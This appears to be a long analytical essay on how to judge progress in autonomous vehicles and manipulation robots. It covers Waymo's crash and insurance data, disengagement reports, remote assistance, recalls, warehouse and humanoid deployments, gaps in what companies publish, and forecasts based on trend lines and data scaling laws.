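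The results for individual cities are less consistent. Collision Repair Mag reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin. The Austin result means very little, because Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers at the four-city average would have had two or three crashes in that distance. The San Francisco result is harder to explain, since Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different crashes, and Waymo warns that the share of human crashes missing from police records may vary by location. If drivers in San Francisco report fewer minor crashes than drivers elsewhere, the IIHS method would underestimate Waymo's advantage in that city.

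Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. These are claims by other people against the insured driver, so they also reflect who was responsible, unlike Waymo's crash counts. Waymo's involvement makes the study less independent than the IIHS one.

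Critics also object that Waymo chooses where to drive. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped. Weighting the human rate by area deals with part of this objection. It can't correct for the time of day, because the traffic data gives only annual averages. The cities in the comparison also have hardly any snow. The results are good evidence only about the streets where Waymo operates.

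The human crash rate also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for estimating how many crashes robotaxis prevent if they replace typical trips, but a careful, sober driver can't use it to judge whether taking a robotaxi would be safer than driving. Waymo acknowledges that it can't compare its cars with careful, sober drivers using road data, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

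A subtler problem is that robotaxis often have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't rule out empty cars having a smaller effect on the injury figures.

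Driverless cars have been involved in too few deaths to estimate their fatality rate reliably, and nobody has fully solved this problem. Waymo cites its reduction in serious injuries and its simulations of past fatal crashes, but a rare software fault could cause a kind of fatal crash that appears in neither the injury data nor the simulations.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

Before these crash statistics existed, journalists and investors often compared companies by their disengagements, which are occasions when the safety driver in a test car takes over because of a technical failure or some other concern. California has required companies to report disengagements every year since 2014, and a low number per mile looks like progress towards autonomy.

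The number of disengagements a company reports depends heavily on the safety driver and the route. A company that tests in busy city traffic and tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts will report more disengagements than one that tests around a quiet business park. A company can also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes the tests more dangerous without improving the software. The count also doesn't distinguish takeovers that prevented a crash from those that were unnecessary.

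The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the state's disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports coved just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. According to California State Assembly figures, nearly half of those miles were in cars with no safety driver to take over. The reports also exclude cars operating under a deployment permit, such as those in Waymo's commercial service. By June 2026 Waymo had driven about 150 million miles without a driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, so forecasters can learn very little from disengagements about the company with the most experience.

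In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing disengagements with other measures, including system failures, sudden braking, police notices for traffic violations, and the number of times a car gets stuck. These would be more useful because they record what the car did and don't depend on a driver's judgement. A company could still reduce its numbers by choosing easier streets.

### Remote assistance and the December 2025 power cut

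Waymo's crash rates measure how well its cars drive with help from remote assistants. The company says this help is part of why it could expand safely, and that an independent audit found its programme follows good industry practice. But Waymo would not tell Senator Markey how often the assistants help. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars are becoming more autonomous or just safer. The ratio of cars to assistants, about 43 to one, is a poor substitute because it also depends on how long each request takes and how much spare capacity Waymo keeps.

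Spare human capacity to answer cars' requests mattered in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars sent requests for human confirmation at the dark junctions, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer blocked the junctions.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive every minute and hardly any car has to wait. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask again after every minute of driving. The assistants can still answer only 140 requests a minute, so each car gets one answer about every seven minutes. It drives for one of those minutes and waits for the other six, even though it drives as well as it did before the power cut.

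Waymo could reduce this risk by programming its cars to ask less often. But a car that crosses a dark junction without asking loses a safety check, so Waymo would need evidence that the check was unnecessary. Under California rules announced in April 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

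Crash statistics don't count a robotaxi that blocks a junction without hitting anything. Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but omits those in which its car had no contact with anyone, because police records for human drivers also omit them. The comparison with human drivers is fair for crashes, but it doesn't measure delays to traffic or ambulances.

### Freeways, floods and recalls

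Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in 2025 and has withdrawn it twice. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways everywhere because of problems at construction sites (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). It began returning to freeways in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, and Waymo suspended freeway driving in other states, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

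Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It had said in May that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so such failures may be rare. But the ban was reasonable, because the cars shared a weakness that could kill a road worker, and Waymo's earlier fix hadn't removed it. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite a previous restriction and corrective measures (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo's crash comparisons couldn't have revealed this problem, because they cover only surface streets and the cars hadn't hit anyone.

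Waymo has also issued several recalls, which for a robotaxi usually means changing the software:

| When | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars passed school buses that had their stop signs out |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed down for floodwater on faster roads but might not stop |
| June 2026 | Nearly 3,900 | Cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones |

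The flooding recall followed an April incident in which an empty car detected a flooded road and drove on at reduced speed. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo temporarily restricted where and when its cars could drive while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. This is sensible, but when a company avoids the conditions that caused its failures, its crash rate can fall even if the software can't yet handle those conditions.

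Waymo's competitors are much smaller, and outsiders know less about their safety. Amazon's Zoox has launched a service in Las Vegas, and Tesla has launched its Cybercab in Austin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Both companies claim that their cars are safer than human drivers. The IIHS researchers found ten Zoox crashes serious enough for a police report in their data, but they could not calculate a crash rate for Zoox or Tesla because only Waymo had published enough information about its mileage.

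### What a forecaster could have known in 2018

Driverless cars can also be used to test how well early evidence predicts later services. In October 2018, California gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo limited the tests to five communities around its headquarters because it knew the area well, according to Hawkins (2018). By then, forecasters had several years of disengagement reports, RAND's argument about mileage, and California's reports of crashes involving test cars. According to Jang, researchers who analysed the crash reports up to March 2017 found that in most cases another vehicle hit the test car from behind, usually when the test car was almost stationary.

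Some of this evidence was informative. Waymo still has more trouble with rear-end crashes than with most other types, and it still operates only in places it has prepared for. A forecaster could reasonably have expected a public driverless service in a few chosen areas within several years, and Waymo opened one in Phoenix in 2020.

The evidence was nearly useless for predicting how fast the service would grow. Waymo announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, more than four years after the California permit. The service then grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and to 500,000 by May 2026. A sceptic who extrapolated from the earlier pace would have expected only a few million miles by now. Enthusiasts who expected cars to drive themselves anywhere by 2020 were also wrong, as were several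 executives who promised dates.

Even in early 2023, the safety record of driverless cars was too short to justify much confidence. Waymo reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. Two collisions are compatible with a true rate of 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles, and the IIHS later put the human rate at 4.06. The cars could therefore have been much safer than human drivers or nearly twice as dangerous. Anyone who was sure at the time must have relied on other evidence, such as simulations or the record with safety drivers.

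Waymo's success also makes the outcome seem more predictable in hindsight than it was. The number of companies with a California permit to test with a safety driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36. Cruise, once one of Waymo's main rivals, lost its permits for both driverless testing and deployment. A forecaster in 2018 could fairly safely have predicted that at least one of the many companies trying would succeed, but picking the right one would have been much harder.

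### Other cities and other robots

Waymo served 15 US cities in November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its record is some evidence that safety transfers between cities. Its cars had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, two of its newer cities, compared with 0.56 to 0.86 in the three older ones. In both Austin and Atlanta, the rate was over 80% lower than that of human drivers.

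Before Waymo opens a service in a new city, however, it runs trials on closed courses and phased tests on public roads, lets employees ride before the public, and often admits invited passengers before everyone else. Its services in Dallas and Houston took invited passengers from February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. The results are therefore strong evidence that Waymo can repeat this process in similar cities, but weaker evidence that its cars could drive safely on a road nobody had prepared them for, which is what "drive anywhere" implies. The company's plans include some harder tests in Denver, which gets far more snow than the cities in the crash comparison, and in London and Singapore, where people drive on the left.

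The record is much less informative about robots that handle objects. A driverless car mostly has to avoid touching things, but a household robot has to handle them constantly. If a car's software can't interpret a situation, the car can usually stop, which may hold up traffic but is rarely catastrophic. Stopping doesn't remove the danger when a robot is holding a pan of hot oil. Every mile of driving also gives engineers more data on roughly the same task, but a thousand hours of folding towels may do little to help a robot unload a dishwasher.

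Some differences favour household robots. Driving needs extreme reliability because mistakes at speed can kill, and a robotaxi that crashed once in a hundred trips would lose its permit within days. Much of the wait for robotaxis came from having to reach and prove that reliability. Many chores need far less, and DYNA's laundry clients have found that a robot can still be useful if it folds one towel in a hundred badly.

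## The record of robots in warehouses, factories and homes

Robots that handle objects have no public record to match Waymo's. The broadest overview is the February 2026 review by Rivière and Denain, who assessed 14 concrete tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they looked at whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, and judged its reliability, its speed compared with a person, its cost and its transfer to new places and objects. They then assigned the task to one of five stages:

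| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled places | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
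| Pilot deployment | Real work within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items, navigating underwater |

Robots do all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the 11 object-handling tasks. Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, wheeled robots deliver restaurant meals, and small submarines inspect pipes and cables. Rivière and Denain argue that this is mainly because navigation tolerates more error. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but a robot reaching for a glass has to be more accurate.

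A task's stage depends heavily on how the task is defined. The Chinese battery maker CATL already uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, but the cable task is only at the second stage because it is defined as wiring up the inside of a PC. DYNA's robots fold towels for paying clients, but laundry counts as a laboratory skill because the task also includes trousers, sheets and sweaters. These definitions make sense for judging how general a robot's abilities are, but they would mislead someone who only wanted to know whether any robot is used commercially to plug in cables.

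The evidence behind the stages is also uneven. Some of it is companies' own claims, and the warehouse reliability figure of "over 99%, possibly 99.9%" comes from interviews with roboticists. For underwater vehicles, Rivière and Denain found no official figures, so they inferred a reliability well above 99% from several years of commercial use. Commercial use is fairly good evidence of reliability for a machine that nobody can easily reach during a dive, but much weaker evidence for an office robot, which staff can rescue many times a day without anyone outside noticing. Loki Robotics, for example, says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but also that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

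### Amazon's stowing robot

Amazon's engineers have published unusually detailed results for Vulcan, a robot arm that puts items into fabric shelving. The shelves are hard to fill because they are crowded and elastic bands stretch across the front of each bin. People do this job more than 14 billion times a year. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) analysed the robot's latest 100,000 attempts in a large warehouse, where human observers labelled every outcome.

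The robot stowed the item correctly in 85.9% of attempts. In another 9.3%, it failed but kept hold of the item and could try again later, so it lost only time. The remaining 4.8% were defects that someone might have to fix. In most of these, the item fell on the floor. The robot damaged something in 0.24% of all attempts.

The success rate in these data is therefore 86%, 95% or 99.8%, depending on whether a failure means not stowing the item, causing a defect or causing damage. Only the figure for damage reaches the 99% that roboticists mentioned in interviews, although they may have been thinking of other robots or a later version of this one. If robots made 80% of the 14 billion stows, the share of items that Amazon designed the system to handle, a damage rate of 0.24% would mean about 27 million damaged items a year. Hudson and colleagues don't report how often people damage items, so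 it's unclear whether robots would damage fewer.

The success rate also depends on which jobs the robot takes. Its software chooses from up to 32 waiting items and up to 52 bins, and prefers combinations that are likely to work. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when it could put an item straight into free space, and 67% of the time when it first had to push other items aside. Choosing easy jobs is sensible in a warehouse, where people can stow whatever is left, but it means the 86% success rate doesn't apply to a random item and a random bin.

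In March 2025, Amazon's robots each stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for each person on the same floor. One person checked items for damage, removed unsuitable ones such as liquids, and fed the rest to three robots. Three robots stow 672 items an hour, so each person could get up to 2.8 times as much stowed as by working alone.

The real gain must be smaller because other people have to deal with the robots' mistakes. At the reported rates, each robot would drop about ten items an hour. Hudson and colleagues say that the system must also run without people clearing jams or restarting it, but they don't report how often people had to step in. The robots may often have been idle. In a separate test at one station, the same software averaged 308 items an hour, compared with the monthly average of 224. Interruptions could explain the difference, but so could fuller shelves or a different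 mix of items.

### Humanoids in warehouses and car plants

The humanoids with the longest commercial record are Agility Robotics' Digits, which carry plastic totes to a conveyor belt at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. They have moved more than 100,000 totes since June 2024, according to Agility Robotics (2026). If the total is close to 100,000, they averaged about 160 totes per weekday, which is fewer than the items one of Amazon's robots stows in an hour. But the total could be much higher, and the company doesn't say how many Digits shared the work.

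Agility also reports over 65,000 hours of operation, but Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026) points out that those hours cover all its customers, so they don't show how many totes a Digit moves per hour at GXO. According to Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*, Agility puts Digit's accuracy at GXO at about 98%. That would mean about 2,000 errors in 100,000 totes, which could range from crooked placements to dropped totes that stopped the line.

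Digit still works in areas that people stay out of, according to Begeek's *Agility Robotics défie Tesla avec son hub géant à Fremont*, so its record is little evidence of how it would behave in a crowded aisle. The current model works two hours for each hour of charging, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, so one robot can work at most 16 hours a day. The company says its next model will work more than 20 hours a day and will be able to work close to people.

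GXO's decision to use Digit at two more warehouses from early 2027 may be better evidence than any of these totals, since GXO knows how often its staff have to help. But GXO has more than 1,000 sites, so trying a robot at three of them is still cautious. KultureGeek's *Digit* notes that the announcement doesn't say how many robots will go to the new sites, and suggests judging the robots on availability, human interventions, incidents avoided and cost per tote. Agility's fleet software already tracks availability and the average time between incidents, so the company could publish at least some of these figures.

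The operating hours are clearer for Figure's trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two robots took part, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). They picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them, three at a time, on a fixture for other robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports over 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. The trial lasted 11 months, but 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot.

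These totals also imply a rough average pace. Ninety thousand parts make 30,000 loads, or one every 150 seconds, whereas BMW's line required one every 84 seconds. Figure's totals don't show the reason for the difference. The robots may have met the requirement while loading and spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, or they may have been too slow or stopped for repairs, with people doing the other loads.

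Figure wanted the robots to load all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time and to need no interventions during a shift. It says it logged every intervention, but it doesn't report whether the robots met either target. A 99% success rate would allow two or three bad loads per shift, so the robots could have met the accuracy target and still needed help every day.

BMW was satisfied enough to continue with the next model, Figure 03, but gave it a different job. It sorts parts from large containers into trolleys in the order the assembly line needs them, according to TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026). A reporter for the trade magazine Automotive Manufacturing Solutions watched it do this at the plant (*Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*). This is good evidence that BMW sees promise in humanoids, but not that the sheet-metal job was worth giving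 to one permanently.

### Connectors, boxes and medicines

CATL's humanoids plug in connectors that hang from flexible cables, a job roboticists consider especially difficult because the cables twist and sag. Rivière and Denain report the company's claim of 99% reliability at human speed, but give no number of connectors or hours of work. For comparison, they cite a laboratory robot that inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure but took 27 seconds for each. If CATL's claim is accurate, its robots are much faster at a harder task. At a 1% failure rate, a robot that attempted 2,000 connections in a shift would still fail 20 times, which could leave people a lot of work unless the robot detected the failures and tried again.

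Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, is the most commercially established of these machines but one of the least documented. Rivière and Denain describe it as fully available to buy, at an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and apparently faster than a person. They cite its use in Gap's warehouses as a real deployment, but don't report how many boxes it unloaded or how often staff had to clear a jam. Companies that pay this much presumably find the robot useful, though they may accept a fair amount of human help if it spares workers from lifting heavy boxes.

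In May 2026, a journalist from Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off a shelf in a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute. The robot took about 40 seconds per item, and Galbot had to train it separately on every new item. The company said its newer installations were twice as fast.

A Galbot robot also began serving a pharmacy in Beijing's Haidian District in March 2026, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). ChoZan's *Galbot G1 and What a Wheeled Humanoid Means for Operations* collects figures from Chinese media and district officials: up to 5,000 products, a peak capacity of 370 orders a day, a grasp success rate of about 99.5% and a reduction of more than 50% in labour per shop. At 40 seconds each, 370 single-item orders would take just over four hours, so a slow robot could easily keep up with a small pharmacy that is open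 around the clock. At that volume, it would fail to grasp an item about twice a day. Staff handle exceptions at Galbot's sites, according to the investor research firm Sacra, which doesn't say how often.

The need for retraining is a more serious limit than speed. If Galbot still has to train the robot on each new product, and a tenth of a pharmacy's 5,000 products change every year, the robot would need 500 training jobs a year. Galbot could share the results among all the pharmacies that stock each product, so the cost per shop might become small. Sharing would be harder for homes, because they have no product catalogue and no two households own exactly the same things.

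### Homes

Robots have been common in homes for years, but nearly all of them do a single narrow job. Rivière and Denain estimate that robotic vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers together make up a market of about $10 billion, which they take as a sign that people would also want robots with broader skills. But extrapolating from sales could mislead, because these robots became common while their skills stayed narrow. A robotic vacuum cleaner mostly avoids objects, and if it gets stuck under the sofa, its owner can pull it out. Hardly anyone counts these failures because they don't matter much.

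1X is trying to sell its humanoid NEO as a general household robot, for $20,000 or $499 a month. An operator controlled it for every task in the Wall Street Journal's 2025 test, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even so, it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The robot was slow even with a human supplying perception and judgement, which suggests that better software alone wouldn't have made it quick at housework.

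It's less clear what has happened since, including how many households have a NEO and what it does for them all week. SMARTmania reports that 1X has a factory in California producing the robots, and that customers outside the United States will have to wait until at least 2027. In October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, announced that humanoids had finally arrived in people's flats, with the awkward detail that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls NEO.

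NEO appears to handle only short, basic tasks alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives the example of opening a door, and says that anything taking more than 30 seconds is probably too much. For harder chores, owners can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely. The owner has to approve access each time, and lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is in control. 1X uses these sessions as training data, so it expects NEO to need less help over time.

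The share of NEO's working time during which an operator steers it would therefore be one of the most useful numbers in home robotics. 1X should be able to calculate it, because customers book every session. If the share fell from 60% to 10% over a year while owners kept asking for the same chores, that would be strong evidence that the robots were learning. The share would fall just as much if owners had given up on the difficult chores, so 1X would also have to publish which tasks people requested.

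The subscription price roughly limits how much help 1X can afford in the long run. If an operator cost $25 an hour, 20 hours of steering a month would use up the whole $499. A company can lose money on early customers to collect data, so they may now be getting more help than the price covers. But the business probably can't survive for long at that price unless the robot soon does most of its work alone.

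Other companies are in a similar position or at an earlier stage. Unitree has told customers that most tasks will require teleoperation at first, according to BGR. Sunday Robotics' home robot was still in early testing when Rivière and Denain wrote their review. Figure's 56% success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes is more informative than sales numbers, but it comes from a company test rather than months of ordinary use.

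### What the companies don't publish

The amount of detail available for these deployments varies a great deal:

| Deployment | Source of the figures | Work done | Running time | Failures | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's stowing robot | Amazon | 100,000 attempts analysed | Not given | 14% of attempts, sorted by type | One person feeds three robots; repairs and jams not given |
| Digit at GXO | Agility | Over 100,000 totes | Given only for all customers together | About 2% | Not given |
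| Figure 02 at BMW | Figure | Over 90,000 parts | Over 1,250 hours | Target only | Target only |
| CATL's humanoids | CATL | Not given | Not given | About 1% | Not given |
| Galbot's pharmacy robot | Chinese media and officials | Up to 370 orders a day | Not given | About 0.5% of grasps | Staff handle exceptions |

Waymo must report its crashes, but a company, a customer or an official chose to release the numbers in this table. Businesses have reasonable motives for keeping other numbers private, since publishing intervention rates would help competitors and reveal how a customer runs its warehouse. But selective release makes the published numbers look better than the full set would.

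Failed pilots are the clearest case of results missing from the public record. Suppose 20 factories try a robot and five decide to keep it. If the supplier announces the five renewals and nobody announces the 15 cancellations, the public record shows five successes and no failures. In its October release, Agility mentions three paying manufacturers that have chosen to stay anonymous. The company says this is normal for early customers, and it may be, but outsiders would have no way of knowing if one of them quietly ended its programme.

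Sales and production figures don't measure how much work robots do autonomously, because a robot that has left the factory may be idle. Amazon has over a million robots, but most have only limited autonomy. Agility's factory could build up to 10,000 Digit robots a year, while outside observers cited by Begeek estimate that several dozen are in pilots or paid work.

Even an accurate count of finished tasks can hide large differences in autonomy. Here are two imaginary companies whose robots carry totes:

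| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Totes moved | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Robot working hours | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Human interventions | 500 | 5,000 |
| Totes moved per intervention | 200 | 20 |
| Staff time spent helping, at 6 minutes each | 50 hours | 500 hours |
| Robots that one fully occupied attendant could support | 100 | 10 |

Both companies could truthfully announce 100,000 totes and 5,000 hours of operation. They could also report the same accuracy, if staff at company B corrected most mistakes before a tote reached the conveyor. But company B's robots need help ten times as often. One attendant could look after a few robots at either company. With 1,000 robots, company A would need at least 10 attendants on duty and company B at least 100. That difference might determine whether the robots saved any money.

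The intervention rate can mislead too. If company A's robots handle identical totes on a single route while company B's handle damaged ones in a busy building, B's robots could be more capable even if they need more help. A simple count also leaves out how long each intervention lasts. Answering a robot's question may take five seconds, while steering it through a whole chore may take an hour.

### What a useful public record would contain

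A useful record would start with the task and the operating conditions at each site, including any preparation people do, such as Amazon's workers removing liquids. It would give the number of robots, their scheduled hours and the hours they worked. It would count all attempts and sort the outcomes by a written criterion, separating failures that only waste time from those that leave a mess or break something.

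The record should list human help separately, counting both the occurrences and the minutes. It should distinguish on-site rescues, remote answers and teleoperation, because a robot that asks more questions but rarely needs steering may well be becoming more autonomous. It should also give the date and software version, so that a move to an easier site isn't mistaken for an improvement in the robot. Someone outside the company should check a sample of the logs against video.

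Most of this is feasible. Hudson and colleagues sorted 100,000 outcomes by type, Figure logged its interventions, and Agility's software tracks the time between incidents. Companies that worry about revealing a customer's volumes could publish rates instead of totals, as long as they also gave the approximate number of attempts.

Records of deployments that ended would be the hardest to obtain. To help with this, companies could register each pilot before it starts, with its planned length and target, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If a company registered 20 pilots and reported on five, forecasters could at least ask what happened to the other 15.

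## Extrapolating from trends in performance, data and production

Forecasters often predict what robots will do in 2030 by plotting several years of measurements, fitting a line and extending it. The line gives them a rate of change, which a single test can't. But they have to assume that the measure will still matter in 2030 and that whatever drove the past improvement will continue. For example, if a robot folds towels twice as fast every year, it will eventually fold them faster than they arrive, and its folding speed will no longer determine how much laundry gets done.

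An exponential trend isn't necessarily fast, either. Brooks (2026) gives the example of quantum computers in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Between 2001 and late 2024, the largest number a quantum computer had factored grew from 4 bits to 35, which is 31 doublings in 23 years. Common encryption uses numbers of at least 1,024 bits. At the same rate, quantum computers would need more than 700 years to factor numbers that large (Brooks says 500). A forecaster therefore needs to know how many doublings are left as well as how quickly they come.

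### Borrowing a rate from another field

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a system's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the system completes with 50% success. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this measure to several existing benchmarks and to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Horizons in software, mathematics and science were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

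The driving data came from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two independent apps. METR took the average distance between disengagements, left out software versions with few miles, and gave city streets and highways equal weight. It then converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with *k* minutes between them on average, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). That chance is one half when *t* = *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. A car that averages 500 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on highways, drives for 12.5 hours between them on average and has a time horizon of about 8 hours 40 minutes.

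METR warns that owners might use the software only where they know it works. METR's bigger concern is that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data needed to compare them. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes Tesla's software, not self-driving in general. Like any measure based on disengagement counts, it can also change when drivers' habits or routes change, even if the software doesn't.

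The other fields may seem to be improving faster than driving partly because METR measured them with benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and easy to score, so developers can improve on them quickly, and researchers may prefer to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Driving was the only field with results from everyday use, so its slower rate could reflect either the difficulty of driving or this difference in measurement.

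Time horizons might not suit robots that handle objects. They only make sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine, and METR found almost no such relationship for questions about videos. Picking up a wet plate takes a person a second but may be harder for a robot than an hour of folding towels. METR lists task-by-task results from RLBench, the simulated tabletop benchmark, among the data that could help test this.

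An extrapolation depends heavily on the rate of improvement chosen. If a driverless vehicle travels 500 miles between interventions and its operator needs 50,000, that distance must increase a hundredfold, or double log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 times.

| Rate borrowed from | Doublings per year | Years to reach 50,000 miles | Years to reach 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driving software | 0.6 | 11 | 17 |
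| Software tasks since 2019 (one every 7 months) | 1.7 | 4 | 6 |
| Software tasks in 2024 (one every 4 months) | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the vehicle actually travels only 250 miles between interventions, the date moves by one doubling, which is 20 months at Tesla's rate and four months at the fastest rate. Even raising the target tenfold changes the date less than switching between the top and bottom rows. A forecaster could argue for either row. Robots now run on neural networks similar to those behind the software results in the bottom row, but like the cars in the top row, they have to learn about a physical world that developers can't copy onto more computers. To choose between the rows, a forecaster needs to know what causes robots to improve.

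### Scaling laws for robot policies

Scaling laws describe the effect of one possible cause, more training data. The usual form is a power law, *Y* = *βX*^*α*, where *Y* is the error, *X* is the amount of data, and *β* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to their results. *α* is negative, so the error falls as the amount of data grows. The law is a straight line when plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes.

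*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) trained policies on single tasks and tested them with new objects and in new places. Error fell roughly as a power law in the number of different environments and objects in the training data. It did not follow a clear power law in the number of demonstrations when the environments and objects stayed the same, so recording another thousand demonstrations in one kitchen may improve a policy little.

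For one task, positioning a computer mouse, Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations of environment and object. They had fitted the law to only six data points. They recognised that some error might remain however much data they added, but six points were too few to estimate how much. If the remaining error were 2%, the robot would never reach 0.99, and they probably could not have detected this limit from six points.

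In November 2025, the robotics company behind Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a power law at a much larger scale. Its models had trained on 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recordings of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company fitted

*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^*α*,

where *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining and *D*_c is another fitted constant. Here *α* is positive because *D* is in the denominator. *L* is the model's error when it predicts the next action in recordings that it hasn't seen. If *α* were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. A reliable law can therefore still describe very slow progress.

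Generalist AI also found that a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. A laboratory that had tested only the small model might have concluded that more data no longer helped. Sceptics who see a plateau should therefore check whether the model was large enough to benefit from more data.

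Several later studies also found improvement with more data, but they measured different things. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fits its law to prediction error. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates on 25 tasks rose as the pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with broadly similar trends on three types of robot. *IronMind* (2026) reports that prediction error fell steadily between 250 and 10,000 hours. Over that range, one measure of the error in the model's predicted hand movements fell from 37.8 to 25.8 centimetres. That error is still too large for picking up a mug, but the model made these predictions without correcting itself as it moved, which a working robot would do.

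*EgoScale* (2026) comes closer to what a forecaster needs because it links the amount of data to the performance of physical robots. It pretrained a model on first-person video of people using their hands. Increasing the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours raised the robots' average task completion score from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling off.

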